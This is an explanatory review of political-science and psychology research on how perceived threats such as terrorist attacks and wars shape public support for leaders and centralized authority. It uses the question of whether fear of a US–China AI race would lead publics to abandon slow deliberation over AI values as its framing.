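# Perceived threat and public demand for centralized authority

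## The question and how it is studied

People who come to believe their country is in danger often change what they want from their government. Some approve more of the leader, and some accept limits on liberties that they would otherwise defend. Some come to prefer centralized authority, meaning power concentrated in one leader, office or agency, with fewer checks from courts, parliaments or public debate. Political scientists and psychologists study these reactions as responses to perceived threat, which is a person's belief that something they value is in danger, regardless of the actual danger. Most of their evidence comes from terrorist attacks, wars and epidemics.

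Artificial intelligence has raised a newer version of the question. Politicians in Washington now talk of an AI race, in which countries, chiefly the United States and China, compete to build the most powerful AI first. Some philosophers and AI researchers have proposed that humanity take its time deciding what advanced AI should value. If the public came to believe that a rival was about to win the race, would people want to abandon that slow process?

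### Slow deliberation and the argument against waiting

Deliberation over AI values means an intentionally slow public or expert process for deciding what goals and values advanced AI should serve. Proposals differ widely in who deliberates and for how long. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) suggests that a powerful AI should first work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and then act where those wishes agree. For example, Fred asks for box A because he guesses that it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in the sense that matters to Yudkowsky, Fred wants box B. Under this scheme, a machine computes the answer without any debate, and the slow part for humans is the years of work on the starting program. One of Yudkowsky's aims was to give people no motive to fight over that program.

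The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill argue that once humanity has reduced the risk of its own destruction to an acceptable level, it should hold a "long reflection" to work out what is of value before starting irreversible projects. The EA Forum encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* lists lengths that writers have suggested, from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's perhaps a million years. *For A Deep Reflection* opens with a passage from Ord's book *The Precipice* in which the reflection begins only after humanity has reached safety, so it is not meant to take place during a race. A race could still prevent it if the winner builds its values into a system that nobody can later change.

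A more modest version already exists in the principles that AI companies write for their systems to follow. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out such principles for Claude, and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses the text in training. OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, and has asked the public about it. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a set of contentious prompts. A model ranked the same answers by the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. OpenAI adopted some of the changes these disagreements suggested, postponed others and set others aside. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts, and OpenAI listed more time for deliberation as a future improvement, so the exercise was closer to an opinion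 poll than to a debate.

Anthropic has begun conversations with philosophers, clergy, lawyers and others that might inform Claude's constitution. Critics doubt that consultation settles who is in charge. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review essay, argues that *Claude's Constitution* leaves the decision with Anthropic, and that the document's thoroughness closes off questions that should stay open to the public. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) calls for a citizens' assembly, independent of the companies and national governments, with a say over how fast the technology develops.

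In its strongest form, the argument against waiting is that the first country to build AI far more capable than anyone else's will gain a military and economic lead that others may never close. If one country stops, its rival will not stop just because of that. Values matter only if they end up in the winning system, so a country that consults its citizens for ten years and then loses will have good values but no AI to apply them to. Supporters conclude that it is better to adopt a rough set of democratic values now and fix it later than to arrive at an excellent set too late.

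Leading figures in American politics and AI have made parts of this argument. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its edge over China, according to a Reuters report cited by Qi (2026) in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI might leave it to authoritarian powers, that building it too fast is reckless, and that companies must now slow down. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also complained that politics moves too slowly for AI, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

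The premises are open to dispute. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepted that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asked what a "lead" in AI consists of, how long it would last, and how a marginal advantage in one model would lead to military domination. The claim that a rival will never wait has looked a little weaker since November 2026, when President Trump said he and President Xi Jinping of China had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, though jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, noted that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. The logic also has a gap, because the argument counts against deliberation only where development has to stop for it. OpenAI could survey 1,000 people while its engineers kept working, but an assembly with real power over the pace of development might well slow them down.

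For public opinion, though, the soundness of the argument matters less than whether people believe it.

### Four reactions, and the gap between accepting and demanding

Discussions of fear and politics often conflate four reactions that can occur separately. The most familiar is approval of the leader. A rally effect is a short-term rise in approval of, or trust in, leaders and institutions after a national crisis, and the best-known case followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. Approval is a judgment about how a leader is doing the job, so a person can approve of a leader without wanting the office to have more power.

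Wanting power concentrated is a view about the rules, and people can hold it while despising whoever is in office. Tolerating curtailed liberties is a view about what the state may do to citizens. Someone may accept phone surveillance or a curfew and still insist that parliament vote on it and judges review it. Wanting a decision made without debate is a preference about procedure, which is separate from who holds power. A legislature can pass a bill overnight with no discussion and keep all its power, and an autocrat can consult experts for years before deciding.

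Dropping deliberation over AI values would mean deciding them without debate. Even a well-documented jump in presidential approval after an attack is not direct evidence that the public would support this. Researchers would have to show that the people who rally behind the president also lose patience with debate.

People demand a measure when they bring it up unprompted, rank it above other things they want, or punish politicians who refuse it. Saying yes when an interviewer describes the measure shows only that they accept it, and requires no sacrifice from them. A large majority can accept a policy that almost nobody would have thought to ask for.

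Voters who back an emergency measure may also have taken the idea from an elite cue, a signal from politicians, officials or media about how to interpret an event. When the Chinese startup DeepSeek released a language model in January 2025, few Americans could judge what it meant for national power. Liu and Widder (2026) recall in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* that within days the Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer was speaking of AI's "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957.

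A perceived threat can be physical, meaning a danger to life or safety such as a terrorist attack, or normative, meaning a danger to shared values or respect for authority. People could see an AI race as either kind, depending on whether they picture a rival's weapons or the spread of its values through widely used AI systems. Some people may also react more strongly to threats because of an authoritarian predisposition, a stable leaning toward conformity and obedience over individual autonomy. Researchers usually measure this predisposition with questions about raising children, such as whether it is more important for a child to be obedient or self-reliant. These questions don't mention leaders, parties or dangers, which helps researchers separate the predisposition from the political views it might explain.

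### How researchers measure the effect of a threat

Researchers cannot observe the same country both with and without an attack. For sudden shocks, they often use the unexpected-event design instead, which compares people who happened to answer a survey just before the shock with people who answered just after it. Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández explain the logic in *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*. If the interview date is unrelated to respondents' views and nothing else changes at the same time, the shock divides the sample much as a coin toss would, and the difference between the two groups is the effect of the shock.

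In a hypothetical example, a polling firm is halfway through 2,000 interviews when a rival country unveils an AI system far ahead of anything at home. One question is whether the government should set the rules for AI immediately, without further public consultation. Among people interviewed before the news, 40% say yes, compared with 50% of those interviewed after it.

At face value, the news moved ten people in every hundred. Forty would have said yes anyway, and fifty still do not. Sampling error on a gap like this is about four points either way, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the two groups contain different people:

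| | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sample in paid work | 50% | 80% |
| Yes among people in paid work | 50% | 54% |
| Yes among everyone else | 30% | 34% |
| Yes overall | 40% | 50% |

Support rose by only four points among workers and by the same amount among non-workers. The other six points come from the make-up of the sample. Workers favored a quick decision from the start, and because they are harder to reach at home, more of them were in the later interviews. Suppose also that support had already been rising by half a point a week, and that the later interviews took place an average of four weeks after the earlier ones. That trend accounts for another two points. The remaining two are too few to distinguish from zero in a survey of this size, and even they might be due to a presidential speech the next evening.

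Real surveys have the same problem. In the European Social Survey, Muñoz and colleagues found that older people and people outside the labor market tended to answer early, and that in 18 of 21 countries people who took more attempts to reach answered later. *Nonrandom Timing, Biased Inference?*, a thesis from the University of California, Los Angeles, warns that when interviewers work through a country region by region, the people interviewed before the shock may live in different places from those interviewed after it.

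Correction can also increase an estimated effect. Muñoz and colleagues applied the method to the attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo in January 2015, which happened in the middle of the survey's French interviews. Satisfaction with the government, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 0.88 points higher among people interviewed afterward. When they kept only interviews within twenty days of the attack, reweighted the groups to resemble each other and allowed for regional differences, the estimate rose to 1.07, but the sample fell from 1,867 people to 301. The estimate also includes the effects of events that the attack set off, such as mass demonstrations that brought together politicians of all parties. Of the 44 published studies they reviewed, 33 compared the make-up of the two groups and only 11 checked for a trend already under way.

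Bertoli, Jakli and Pascoe (2026), in *Analyzing the impact of events through surveys*, put the pitfalls into a single sum:

observed difference = true effect + who answers + passage of time + anticipation + misreporting

In the invented survey, differences in who answered accounted for six points and the passage of time for two. Anticipation occurs when people see an event coming and change their minds before it happens. Misreporting occurs when the event changes how candidly people answer. Bertoli and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Singh and Tir, which found that threatening, violent events push respondents toward socially desirable answers. Part of a surge in support for a leader could therefore reflect greater reluctance to criticize the leader.

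This design is hard to apply to AI because the sense of a race builds up over years of headlines, whereas an attack happens at a known time. The DeepSeek release is one of the few events that might serve as a dividing line.

A panel survey interviews the same people again, which largely avoids the problem of different people answering each time, provided that few drop out. But people may repeat their earlier answers and so hide a real change, as Bertoli and colleagues note, and the second interview often comes long after the event, when the effect may have faded.

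In a survey experiment, researchers randomly give respondents different texts or questions, so that differences in answers show the effect of the text. For example, half might read that China is six months from overtaking the United States in AI, and the other half a neutral paragraph. Random assignment avoids most of the difficulties above, but Muñoz and colleagues caution that the treatments are artificial and that their effects can be short-lived. A null result is also hard to interpret, since people who have heard about the race for years may have already reacted to it.

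In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between packages of features that the researcher combines at random. For example, two plans for governing AI might differ in who decides, how long the public has to comment, whether courts can overrule the outcome, and how far ahead of China the country would end up. From thousands of these choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature adds to a plan's chance of being chosen. This measures demand more accurately than a yes-or-no question does, because respondents have to give up one thing to get another.

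The easiest evidence to collect is a correlation between attitudes. Suppose people who worry more about China also tend to favor a strong leader. The worry may have produced the preference, but people who already like strong leaders may be quicker to see threats, or an authoritarian predisposition may cause both. A correlation from a single survey is compatible with all three explanations.

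## Why support for leaders rises after a shock, and when it does not

Gallup asked Americans for more than 80 years whether they approved of the way the president was handling the job, so approval has the longest record of any public reaction to danger. The political scientist John Mueller gave the rally effect its name. His *Presidential Popularity from Truman to Johnson* (1970) used about 300 Gallup readings from 1945 to January 1969 to estimate how much approval depended on time in office, major international events, economic slumps and war.

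To count as a rally point, an event had to be international, directly involve the United States and particularly the president, and be "specific, dramatic, and sharply focused", a phrase from Mueller's later book quoted in *Anatomy of a Rally Effect* (Hetherington and Nelson, 2003). The event did not have to be a success, and Mueller found that approval tended to rise after good and bad events alike. President Kennedy's rating peaked after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, though Mueller thought it also helped that Kennedy was new in office.

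Mueller listed five kinds of event: sudden military interventions, major diplomatic moves, dramatic technological developments, summits with the Soviet Union, and major developments in ongoing wars. Richard Brody, another political scientist, later extended the record through the Reagan years. Approval was as likely to fall as to rise after summits and wartime developments, but it rose after more than three-quarters of the 45 events of the other three kinds.

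Mueller's example of a technological development was Sputnik, which Schumer also invoked after DeepSeek's release. But the count of 45 combines technological developments with interventions and diplomacy, so it doesn't show that a rival's invention alone can raise support for a president. A sense of an AI race that builds up over years would also not meet Mueller's third condition.

Hetherington and Nelson argue that Americans think better of a president after a terrible event because the office combines two roles. The president both runs the government and stands for the nation, while Britain divides these roles between a prime minister and a monarch. In their account, people respond to the president during a crisis as a symbol of the country. Later people go back to judging the president as a politician, and how soon they do so depends partly on when opposition leaders resume their criticism.

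### George W. Bush after September 11

Just before the September 11 attacks, 51% of Americans approved of George W. Bush. Less than two weeks later, 90% did, the highest approval rating Gallup has measured for any president.

| Date | Approval | Context |
|---|---|---|
| September 10, 2001 | 51% | Day before the attacks |
| September 15, 2001 | 86% | |
| September 22, 2001 | 90% | Peak |
| November 2002 | 63% | Midterm elections |
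| March 2003 | 58%, then 71% | Before and after the invasion of Iraq |
| December 2003 | 56%, then 63% | Before and after the capture of Saddam Hussein |
| November 2004 | 48% | Re-election |
| September 2005 | 40% | Hurricane Katrina, trouble in Iraq |
| May 2006 | 31% | |
| Fall 2008 | 25% | Bank bailout |

George W. Bush's approval rating stayed above 80% for nearly six months after the September 11 attacks and above 70% for ten. Kennedy's rating after the Cuban Missile Crisis and the elder George Bush's after the 1991 Gulf War had almost returned to their starting levels within six to eight months. Nobody can say exactly when the younger Bush's rally ended, because other things soon began to lower his rating, including an election campaign, rising gas prices and the war in Iraq.

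Most of the people who rallied to Bush after the September 11 attacks were Democrats and independents. A month before the attacks, 89% of Republicans already approved of him, so few were left to win over. Between then and September 21, approval rose from 53% to 91% among independents and from 28% to 84% among Democrats. By early October 2002, it had fallen to 45% among Democrats but was only three points below its 98% peak among Republicans. In July 2007, Gallup found 29% approval overall and 7% among Democrats.

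Trust in government also rose after the September 11 attacks, but it fell back much faster than approval of President Bush. In March 2001, 30% of Americans trusted the federal government to do what was right always or most of the time. Two weeks after the attacks, 64% did. That share fell to 49% by December and about 36% by the following July, when Bush's approval was still around 70%.

An ABC News poll from January 2002 helps to explain the drop. The pollsters asked the trust question in two versions. When the question mentioned the economy, health care, Social Security and education, 38% gave a trusting answer. When it mentioned national security and the War on Terrorism, 69% did. Four months after the September 11 attacks, Americans trusted the government on terrorism but were about as doubtful as before on domestic issues. Hetherington and Nelson conclude that a crisis changes the standard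 by which people judge the government, and that trust falls once they return to their usual standard.

The attacks also did not lead more Americans to identify with Bush's party. The share who called themselves Republicans was 32% both in the month before the attacks and just after them.

### Testing the effect on other conflicts

September 11 produced the largest rally on record, so it is a poor guide to what normally happens. Pearl Harbor raised Franklin Roosevelt's approval by only 12 points, although he had fewer critics left to win over. Morris (2026), in *I graphed every president's approval rating during "rally around the flag" events*, found that only three conflicts from the Second World War onward produced clear double-digit increases in net approval (the share who approve minus the share who disapprove). They were the Gulf War (29 points), the Second World War (19) and the invasion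 of Iraq (17).

Lists of famous crises are biased because people remember the crises in which the nation came together. For *Natural Experiments of the Rally 'Round the Flag Effects Using Worldwide Surveys*, Seo and Horiuchi (2022) instead started from 46 militarized interstate disputes, a category that covers threats and displays of force as well as fighting. They used 34,118 survey responses from 27 countries to estimate how each dispute affected approval of the national leader. On average, approval fell. The loss was smaller in some contexts, but Seo and Horiuchi conclude that such disputes generally reduce support for leaders.

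This is strong evidence against the idea that a leader can start a quarrel abroad to become popular at home, but weaker evidence about severe threats. Many militarized disputes are minor, such as a border incident or a warning to a foreign ship. They would not meet Mueller's requirement that an event be dramatic, and people who never felt in danger had no reason to rally.

### What 326 studies of terrorism found

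There are enough studies of terrorism to average their results. Godefroidt's *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes* collects 1,733 estimates from 326 studies conducted between 1985 and 2020, with more than 400,000 respondents in about 30 countries. It converts the estimates to correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and covers three reactions: hostility toward outsiders, political conservatism and rally effects. Conservatism here also includes authoritarian attitudes and support for stricter security policies.

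| Reaction | All studies | Larger in | Smaller in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility toward outsiders | 0.126 | Correlational studies: 0.167 | Studies of exposure to a specific act of violence: 0.044 |
| Conservatism | 0.131 | Studies of emotions about terrorism: 0.178 | Studies of exposure to a specific act of violence: 0.072 |
| Rally effects | 0.090 | Studies of September 11: 0.224 | All other studies: 0.061 |

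All three averages are small. Godefroidt gives the example of someone who feels neutral about both illegal immigrants and the Republican Party, rating each at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. An effect of average size would move that person to about 43 on immigrants and 57 on Republicans. The rally effect is even smaller, and its correlation of 0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the differences between people.

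Research design explains some of the larger numbers. Nearly half of the studies correlated answers from a single survey, so they can't show whether worry produced the hostility or the reverse. The link with hostility was about half as strong in studies that compared people before and after an attack or randomly chose who would read about one. It was also weaker, at 0.062 rather than 0.143, when at least a day passed between measuring terrorism and measuring hostility.

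The size of rally effects varied more with the country and the event than with the study's design. The average correlation was 0.155 in American studies, 0.004 in Israeli ones and 0.053 everywhere else. Whether a paper was about September 11 accounted for 32% of the variation between papers. Correlations were highest where researchers had asked specifically about President Bush, and Godefroidt suspects that much of what the literature calls a rally around the flag was support for Bush himself. Rally studies were also the only group with noticeable signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results and not null ones, so the overall average of 0.090 may be too high.

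The strongest links within conservatism were with authoritarian attitudes (0.170) and support for security measures that restrict civil liberties (0.164). Both are larger than the average link with rallying. Fear of terrorism may therefore be more closely linked to the policies people accept than to how they rate the leader, although these averages combine strong and weak study designs. Only seven studies come from outside the West, and only 2% of the estimates concern far-right violence.

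### Eight attacks in Europe and Israel

A meta-analysis depends on choices made by the researchers whose work it pools, including which attacks they studied. To avoid this, Nägel, Nivette and Czymara (2024) ran all the comparisons themselves in *Do jihadist terrorist attacks cause changes in institutional trust?* They looked for every jihadist attack that killed at least one civilian in a country while the European Social Survey was interviewing people there. They found eight, in France, Germany, the Netherlands, Russia and Israel, and applied the unexpected-event design to each. The survey asks people to rate their trust in the police, the legal system, parliament and politicians from 0 to 10.

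Averaged over the eight attacks, none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. Trust in parliament came closest, rising 0.14 points, but this could easily be chance. The changes varied a great deal from attack to attack. After the murder of the filmmaker Theo van Gogh in Amsterdam in 2004, the Dutch appeared to trust parliament more, but not any other institution. After the bombing of a Moscow airport in 2011, Russians trusted the police and the courts less. The attacks on Christmas markets in Berlin in 2016 and Strasbourg in 2018 made hardly any difference, and neither did a suicide bombing that killed 22 civilians in Tel Aviv in 2003.

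The clearest exception was the attack on Charlie Hebdo. Some measures of trust rose after it, and Muñoz and colleagues found that satisfaction with the government rose too. Nägel and colleagues call the attack an outlier and argue that much of the European evidence for rallies came from cases like it. The response to the attack may have made it different. Nägel, Nivette and Czymara note in *Terrorist attacks rarely increase trust in political leaders* that the killings set off the Je suis Charlie movement, whereas an attack in Chechnya in 2008 hardly made international news.

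An average over only eight attacks could miss a modest effect. With the two Russian cases left out, the estimated rise in parliamentary trust was 0.36 points, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Trust in institutions also differs from approval of a leader, which rose more and stayed high longer than trust in the American case. Still, after most of the eight attacks, confidence in the state did not rise.

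### How long reactions last, and whether people get used to attacks

People can keep believing they are in danger for months. Across three deadly attacks in Britain between 2005 and 2013, the share of people who thought the risk of terrorism was getting worse rose from about 52% to more than 75% within days, and it was still above its earlier level four months later. The London bombings of July 2005 account for most of this lasting increase. After two smaller attacks, at Glasgow airport in 2007 and on the soldier Lee Rigby in 2013, worry largely subsided within a month, about when newspaper coverage faded. Foiled plots to attack airliners alarmed people less and for a shorter time.

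These figures measure perceived threat, which can stay high long after the rally in support for leaders has ended. In January 2002, Americans still trusted the government to handle terrorism while their general trust in it was falling.

Research gives little support to commentators' frequent claim that Western publics have grown numb to terrorism. In more than 800 estimates from 170 studies of Islamist terrorism and opinion in Western democracies, the reported effects do shrink by about 0.01 standard deviations a year from 2001 onward (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread). But 63% of the studies conducted before 2005 were American, many of them about September 11, compared with 22% of later ones. After adjusting for country, number of deaths and research design, the decline almost disappears. People in countries that had already suffered many attacks also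 did not react noticeably less to the next one.

Two attacks at London Bridge, in 2017 and 2019, allow a closer comparison. Both happened during general election campaigns, when tens of thousands of Britons were using a website that matches voters with parties. Among people who used it within three days before or after each attack, support for tough security policies rose by 0.15 to 0.20 standard deviations in 2017 and by 0.12 to 0.13 in 2019. People's sense of being English rose by just under a tenth of a standard deviation both times. The data do not cover approval of the prime minister, and the website's users were younger and more political than the country as a whole. But there was little sign that people had become less responsive to attacks, even though Britain had been through several others shortly before the first and between the two.

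The same may not be true of AI. Attacks in Western countries are rare enough that each one is still a shock, while people who follow the news hear about a new AI model from a rival every few weeks.

### Madrid, Israel and the war with Iran

Some shocks did not produce a rally even though one had looked certain. On March 11, 2004, three days before a general election, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 190 people. The governing People's Party had led in the polls, but it lost to the Socialists with roughly 38% of the vote to their 43%. The government had blamed the Basque separatist group ETA for the bombings despite mounting evidence that Islamists were responsible, and it had earlier taken Spain into the Iraq war although most Spaniards opposed it. An election result is a cruder measure of support than a survey, and some voters were probably punishing the government more for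 its account of the attack than for the attack itself.

Hamas's attack on Israel on October 7, 2023 killed about 1,200 people. Israelis may well have rallied afterward, but not behind Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. In a poll that the newspaper Maariv published within a week, his party, Likud, would have won 19 seats in parliament, down from the 32 it held. The party of Benny Gantz, a former army chief who had just joined an emergency government from the opposition, would have more than tripled its 12 seats.

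The third case is the best documented. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel launched a full-scale air war on Iran and killed its supreme leader. The event seemed to meet all three of Mueller's conditions, since it was international, it was the president's own decision, and it was highly dramatic. *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (Ramsay and Gallagher, 2026) reviewed two months of polling, in which President Trump's average approval was 41% just before the war and 39% by April 7. AP-NORC's *Trump's overall approval rating is steady* (2026) put it at 36% in early February and 37% in June. Reuters' *Trump's approval hits new 36% low as fuel prices surge* (2026) reported a drop from 40% to 36% in one week of March.

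Gallup is missing from this list because it announced in February 2026 that it would stop tracking presidential approval (Manuel 2026). Different pollsters get somewhat different levels, so comparing changes within each series is safer than comparing Trump's 39% with Bush's 90%. None of these series rose by more than a point.

Support for the war itself began low and declined. Early support was highest in a Fox News poll, which found an even split. Most other polls in the first days found between 40% and 44% in favor, and by April 20 a YouGov poll found 31%. The parties hardly moved toward each other. Pew Research Center (2026) found in March that 90% of Democrats and Democratic-leaning independents disapproved of Trump's handling of the conflict, while 69% of Republicans and Republican leaners approved. *The myth of rally round the flag* (Cassier, 2026) reports that in May 62% of independents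 disapproved and 23% approved. Democrats and independents had supplied most of Bush's rally.

In the Fox poll, 61% agreed that Iran posed a real threat to national security. But in a Quinnipiac poll a week into the war, 59% said Iran had not posed an imminent military threat, and 62% said the administration had not clearly explained its reasons. At the start of the war, only 27% told CNN that the United States had tried hard enough at diplomacy. The Washington Times (2026) reported a further explanation, that Americans were tired of foreign wars after Iraq and Afghanistan.

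Many also wanted the president to face more checks, at a time when the theory predicts deference. In CNN's poll from the first two days, 62% said Trump should need approval from Congress for any further military action, and 23% disagreed. The majority fell to 51% when a longer question explained that a pending resolution would require troops to withdraw unless Congress approved the war.

Ramsay and Gallagher caution that the war's effect on approval is hard to isolate because the administration did other unpopular things in the same period, including imposing large tariffs. Those actions might have masked a small rally, but they could not have hidden one like the rally in 2001.

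### What separates the cases

Whether a country was attacked does not by itself determine whether support for its leaders rises. Approval of the US president rose by 18 points after the United States began its air campaign against Iraq in 1991, and by 13 points after it began another in 2003. The governments of Spain and Israel lost support after their countries were attacked.

Blame fits the cases better. Spaniards and Israelis had a specific complaint against their own leaders, and in 2026 many Americans thought their president had chosen an unnecessary war. But September 11 was also an intelligence failure under Bush, and that hardly reduced the rally. People seem to blame a leader only when someone makes the case for it, and leading Democrats were reluctant to do that in 2001.

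A sense of immediate danger helps distinguish 2001 from 2026, but it can't explain the Gulf War rally, when few Americans expected Iraqi missiles at home. Partisan hostility may also matter, since Trump had many critics and won over almost none of them. But Bush had taken office after a bitterly disputed election, and only 28% of Democrats approved of him in August 2001. If Hetherington and Nelson are right about the presidency, rallies around prime ministers should be weaker, because prime ministers don't embody the nation in the same way. Israel's record fits that prediction. But France has a president, and its public rallied after the Charlie Hebdo attack and not after the Strasbourg attack.

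Large shocks are too few and too different from one another to test these explanations against each other properly. At best, the record suggests that big rallies are most likely when a danger is sudden and foreign, and when most people, including the leader's usual opponents, do not blame the leader for it. A Chinese breakthrough in AI would fit this description only partly. It would be foreign and might be sudden, but it would cause no immediate deaths, and the president's opponents could easily blame the government for losing the lead.

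## What fear and anger each do

Blame affects what people feel about an attack as well as what they think of their leader. According to appraisal theory, a psychological account of emotion, people react to their judgment of an event, so two people watching the same news can feel different emotions. Whether they feel afraid or angry depends largely on whether they see someone to blame, how certain they are about what is happening, and whether they think anyone can do anything about it.

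### From judgment to emotion

Suppose there is an explosion in a train station. People who hear the news judge who caused it, how certain the situation is, and how much power they have. They have someone to be angry with if they think a known group planted a bomb on purpose, but not if they think it might have been a gas leak. They are more likely to be afraid if they wonder whether there are more bombs in other stations than if they think the attack is over. They also tend toward fear if they feel helpless and toward anger if they think their side can strike back. All this can happen quickly and without their noticing.

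Fear makes people want to get away from the danger, and anger makes them want to confront whoever caused it. Wayne (2023), in *Terrified or Enraged?*, points out that both can lead people to support military retaliation, but for different reasons. A frightened person may favor an air strike because it could prevent the next attack, or oppose it if it could provoke one. An angry person may favor the strike because the attackers deserve it, even if it leaves the country no safer.

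People who report a lot of fear often report a lot of anger too, which makes the two hard to separate. Anger can lead people to look for someone to blame. In *Emotion Priming and Attributions for Terrorism*, Small, Lerner and Fischhoff found that Americans primed to feel angry offered more causes for the September 11 attacks than those primed to feel sad.

### Angry people see less danger

In November 2001, the psychologist Jennifer Lerner and three colleagues tested whether fear and anger change how people see the same danger. Their experiment, reported in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, used a representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. The participants answered at home through WebTV, a device that connected a television to the internet (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003, *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center*).

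The researchers used real media coverage of the attacks to provoke fear or anger. In an account quoted in Schneier's *Security Perception* (2008), they describe pilot tests that identified which video clips triggered each emotion. People in the fear group estimated the risk of terrorism as higher and planned more precautions than people in the anger group. The same pattern appeared among people who were already fearful or angry. Men were less pessimistic than women, and differences in emotion explained 60% to 80% of that gap.

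Both groups were judging a danger that Americans greatly overestimated. On average, participants estimated a 20% chance that terrorism would directly affect them in the next year and a 48% chance for the "average American", according to The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003). The angry group's lower estimates were therefore closer to the truth, though probably by accident. The experiment had no emotionally neutral group, so it can't show how much of the gap came from fear raising estimates and how much from anger lowering them.

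ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003) reports that angry people also supported tougher policies. Anger can increase support for such policies while making the danger seem smaller, so people may not always demand them because they feel in danger.

### Feeling threatened without feeling anxious

In *Threat, Anxiety, and Support of Antiterrorism Policies*, Huddy, Feldman and colleagues (2005) separated what people believed about terrorism from how they felt. They surveyed 1,549 Americans by telephone between October 2001 and March 2002. They measured perceived threat mainly by asking how concerned people were about further attacks, and anxiety mainly by asking how often people had felt anxious, scared, worried or frightened.

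About 86% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned about another attack, but only 30% had felt frightened sometimes or very often. People who perceived more threat tended to be more anxious (a correlation of 0.57), but perceived threat and anxiety had different political effects. The table shows the estimated change in support, in percentage points, when each rises from low to high and everything else stays the same, for a white man with moderate views and no party affiliation.

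| View | Higher perceived threat | Higher anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Approves of President Bush | +10 | −8 |
| Supports more military action, even with significant US casualties | +21 | −14 |
| Wants the US to take the leading role in solving world problems | +24 | −14 |
| Supports a national identity card | +24 | +9 (could be chance) |
| Supports monitoring ordinary people's calls and emails | +16 | +7 (could be chance) |
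| Worries more about weak antiterrorism laws than about lost liberties | +20 | +4 (could be chance) |

Huddy and colleagues think anxious people opposed military action because it was risky and might bring retaliation. The researchers expected anxious people to favor surveillance at home, since it carries no such risk, but found no clear sign of this. Anxious people were less likely to answer factual questions about Afghanistan, Islam and Osama bin Laden correctly, even though they watched slightly more television news.

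One objection is that the survey asked about feelings toward both the attacks and the American response, so some people may have reported worry because they already disliked the war. When Huddy and colleagues interviewed the same people again in October 2002, they asked only about feelings toward terrorists, and anxious people were still more likely to oppose a war with Iraq. But these are correlations, and the analysis did not include anger. The results show that anxiety did not drive support for retaliation, but they don't identify which emotion did.

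### The case for anger

The psychologist Alan Lambert has argued for more than a decade that anger leads people to rally behind a president when they feel threatened. *Rally effects, threat, and attitude change* (Lambert and colleagues, 2010) examined the role of emotion in sudden shifts of opinion toward American presidents. A 2011 follow-up, *Threat, Politics, and Attitudes*, challenged the usual explanation that anxious people support the president because they want security, and proposed one based on anger.

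Researchers in these studies randomly choose who is exposed to news of terrorism, but not who gets angry about it. They then use a statistical technique called mediation analysis to estimate how much of the news's effect on political views comes through anger. Wayne points out that this estimate can be wrong if something else affects both the anger and the political views. For example, people with hawkish views may get angrier at the news and also like a hawkish president for reasons unrelated to that anger.

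*An Anger-Based Framework for Understanding Terrorism-Driven “Shifts to the Right”* (Eadeh and Lambert, 2025) reports three newer experiments with 2,395 participants in total. WashU's *Research shows anger, not fear, shifts political beliefs* (2025) describes the designs. In one, participants read about a terrorist attack or food intolerance and rated a politician who favored a military or a diplomatic response. In another, they wrote about what made them angry about terrorism, what made them afraid of it, or something irrelevant.

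Shifts toward conservative views were associated with anger, not fear. Angry participants became more supportive of aggressive military policies against Islamists, but their views on abortion and big business did not change. Earlier research by Eadeh found that when the danger concerned health care or the environment, anger moved people toward liberal positions on those issues. Angry people seem to want action against whatever angered them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a threat makes people more conservative or more submissive in general.

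Wayne's own experiment, conducted in March 2021 with 5,499 American adults, randomized both the news participants read and the emotion they were prompted to feel. Most read a realistic but invented report of an attack in the United States that had killed at least two people, while others read a nonpolitical story. The attackers were either jihadists or white nationalists, and the victims were either civilians or soldiers. Some participants then wrote about aspects of terrorism that made them feel angry, afraid or reassured.

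Among people who read about an attack without an emotional prompt, 62% reported more anger than fear, and only 18% reported more fear than anger. Reading about the attack increased anger but not fear. Wayne also analyzed 922,217 tweets from the weeks after 16 real attacks. Tweets contained more angry than anxious language after nine of the attacks, and more anxious than angry language after four.

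Prompts to feel afraid and prompts to feel angry both increased support for retaliation. The evidence was firmer for fear, since the result for anger fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. People's reasons for wanting retaliation differed more clearly. Anger made people more likely to want it as punishment, whereas fear made them want to stop the attackers from striking again. However, the difference between the two groups' desire for punishment was small enough to be due to chance, perhaps because the anger prompts also made people somewhat afraid.

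Anger also depended on party, as Democrats were angrier than Republicans about white nationalist attacks and less angry about jihadist ones. These reactions largely canceled out, so news of an attack barely increased average support for retaliation. When Wayne prompted everyone to feel angry, the effect of party on reactions to the two kinds of attacker shrank by about half. A threat may therefore fail to unite a country if supporters of different parties disagree about who deserves their anger.

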